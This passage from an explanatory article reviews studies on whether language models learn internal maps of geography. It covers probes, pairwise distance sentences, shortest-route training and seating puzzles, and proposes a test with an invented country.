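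More unusually, Xia and colleagues compared the vectors with the map directly, without any fitting. For sets of three places, distances among the vectors correlated strongly with distances on the ground, and so did the angles. This match is much closer than in the taxi model, where knowing the legal moves helped predict the training text. In Xia and colleagues' study, the new text described each place only by its distance and direction from other places.

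The word "local" in the title means that each sentence describes one pair of places, which could be at opposite ends of the city. Each sentence gives a distance and a bearing, which fix one place exactly relative to the other, so 1,023 well-chosen sentences would determine the whole layout. Even the smallest training set covered about 210,000 pairs, with each place paired with some 400 others. The experiment shows that a model can combine pairwise facts into a map, but not that it can do so from a few vague remarks about neighbours.

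The researchers also tested whether learning the layout helped the model with a different task. They trained it on shortest routes through the city's streets but left 200 places out of the training routes. The model never found the exact shortest route between two of these places, but its routes ran in nearly the right direction. They started about 5 km from the right place and ended about 10 km from it, compared with nearly 50 km for a model that had not learned the layout first. The model had therefore used information about location from one kind of text in another, which would be hard if it had only memorized separate distances.

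### From invented worlds to ordinary text

The counterexamples from these studies apply to language models in general, and Llama-2's larger size alone doesn't exempt it. The shortest-route taxi model shows that a linear probe can find a position with over 90% accuracy even in a model that fails after a single detour. The random-walk model shows that bad routes don't prove a bad map. Park's models show that probes can decode the same coordinates from vectors with very different shapes.

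The successes are harder to apply to models trained on ordinary text. They show that a transformer can learn a map by predicting text that contains no coordinates. But places in these worlds have almost no properties besides their location and connections, and each place appears in a great many exact, consistent statements. Ordinary text also associates Rome with emperors, football and the Pope, and it may mention a small town in Lazio in only a few sentences, none of which gives a compass bearing.

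Ordinary text may also resemble the less helpful training sets. People write about journeys someone would want to make and places worth mentioning together, which is closer to shortest routes and championship games than to random walks. But they also write about geography in many ways, including distances, borders, itineraries and weather, and Park's results suggest that such variety pushes a model towards a single shared map. The synthetic studies don't show which effect is stronger.

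Models trained on ordinary text provide a little direct evidence. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "B is two seats away from C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. These models are several generations old, and the taxi study has since shown that a low compression score can have causes other than a missing map.

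Yang and Park repeated their copying experiment on two Pythia models, using facts about invented people, cities and countries instead of coordinates. On questions that combine two facts, copying hidden states from a good seed to a poor one raised the smaller model's accuracy from 22% to 40%. The seed therefore affects results in models trained on ordinary text too, at least at this small scale. Llama-2-70B comes from a single training run, and another run on the same text might have arranged places differently.

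In an experiment between the two extremes, researchers could add an invented country to a language model's ordinary training text, using stories, news reports and travel guides that mention some towns often and others rarely. They could then fit a probe to real places only and see where it puts the invented towns. Varying which kinds of text mention the towns would show whether the model needs stated distances and directions to locate them, or whether the usual mixture of shared weather, food and neighbours is enough.
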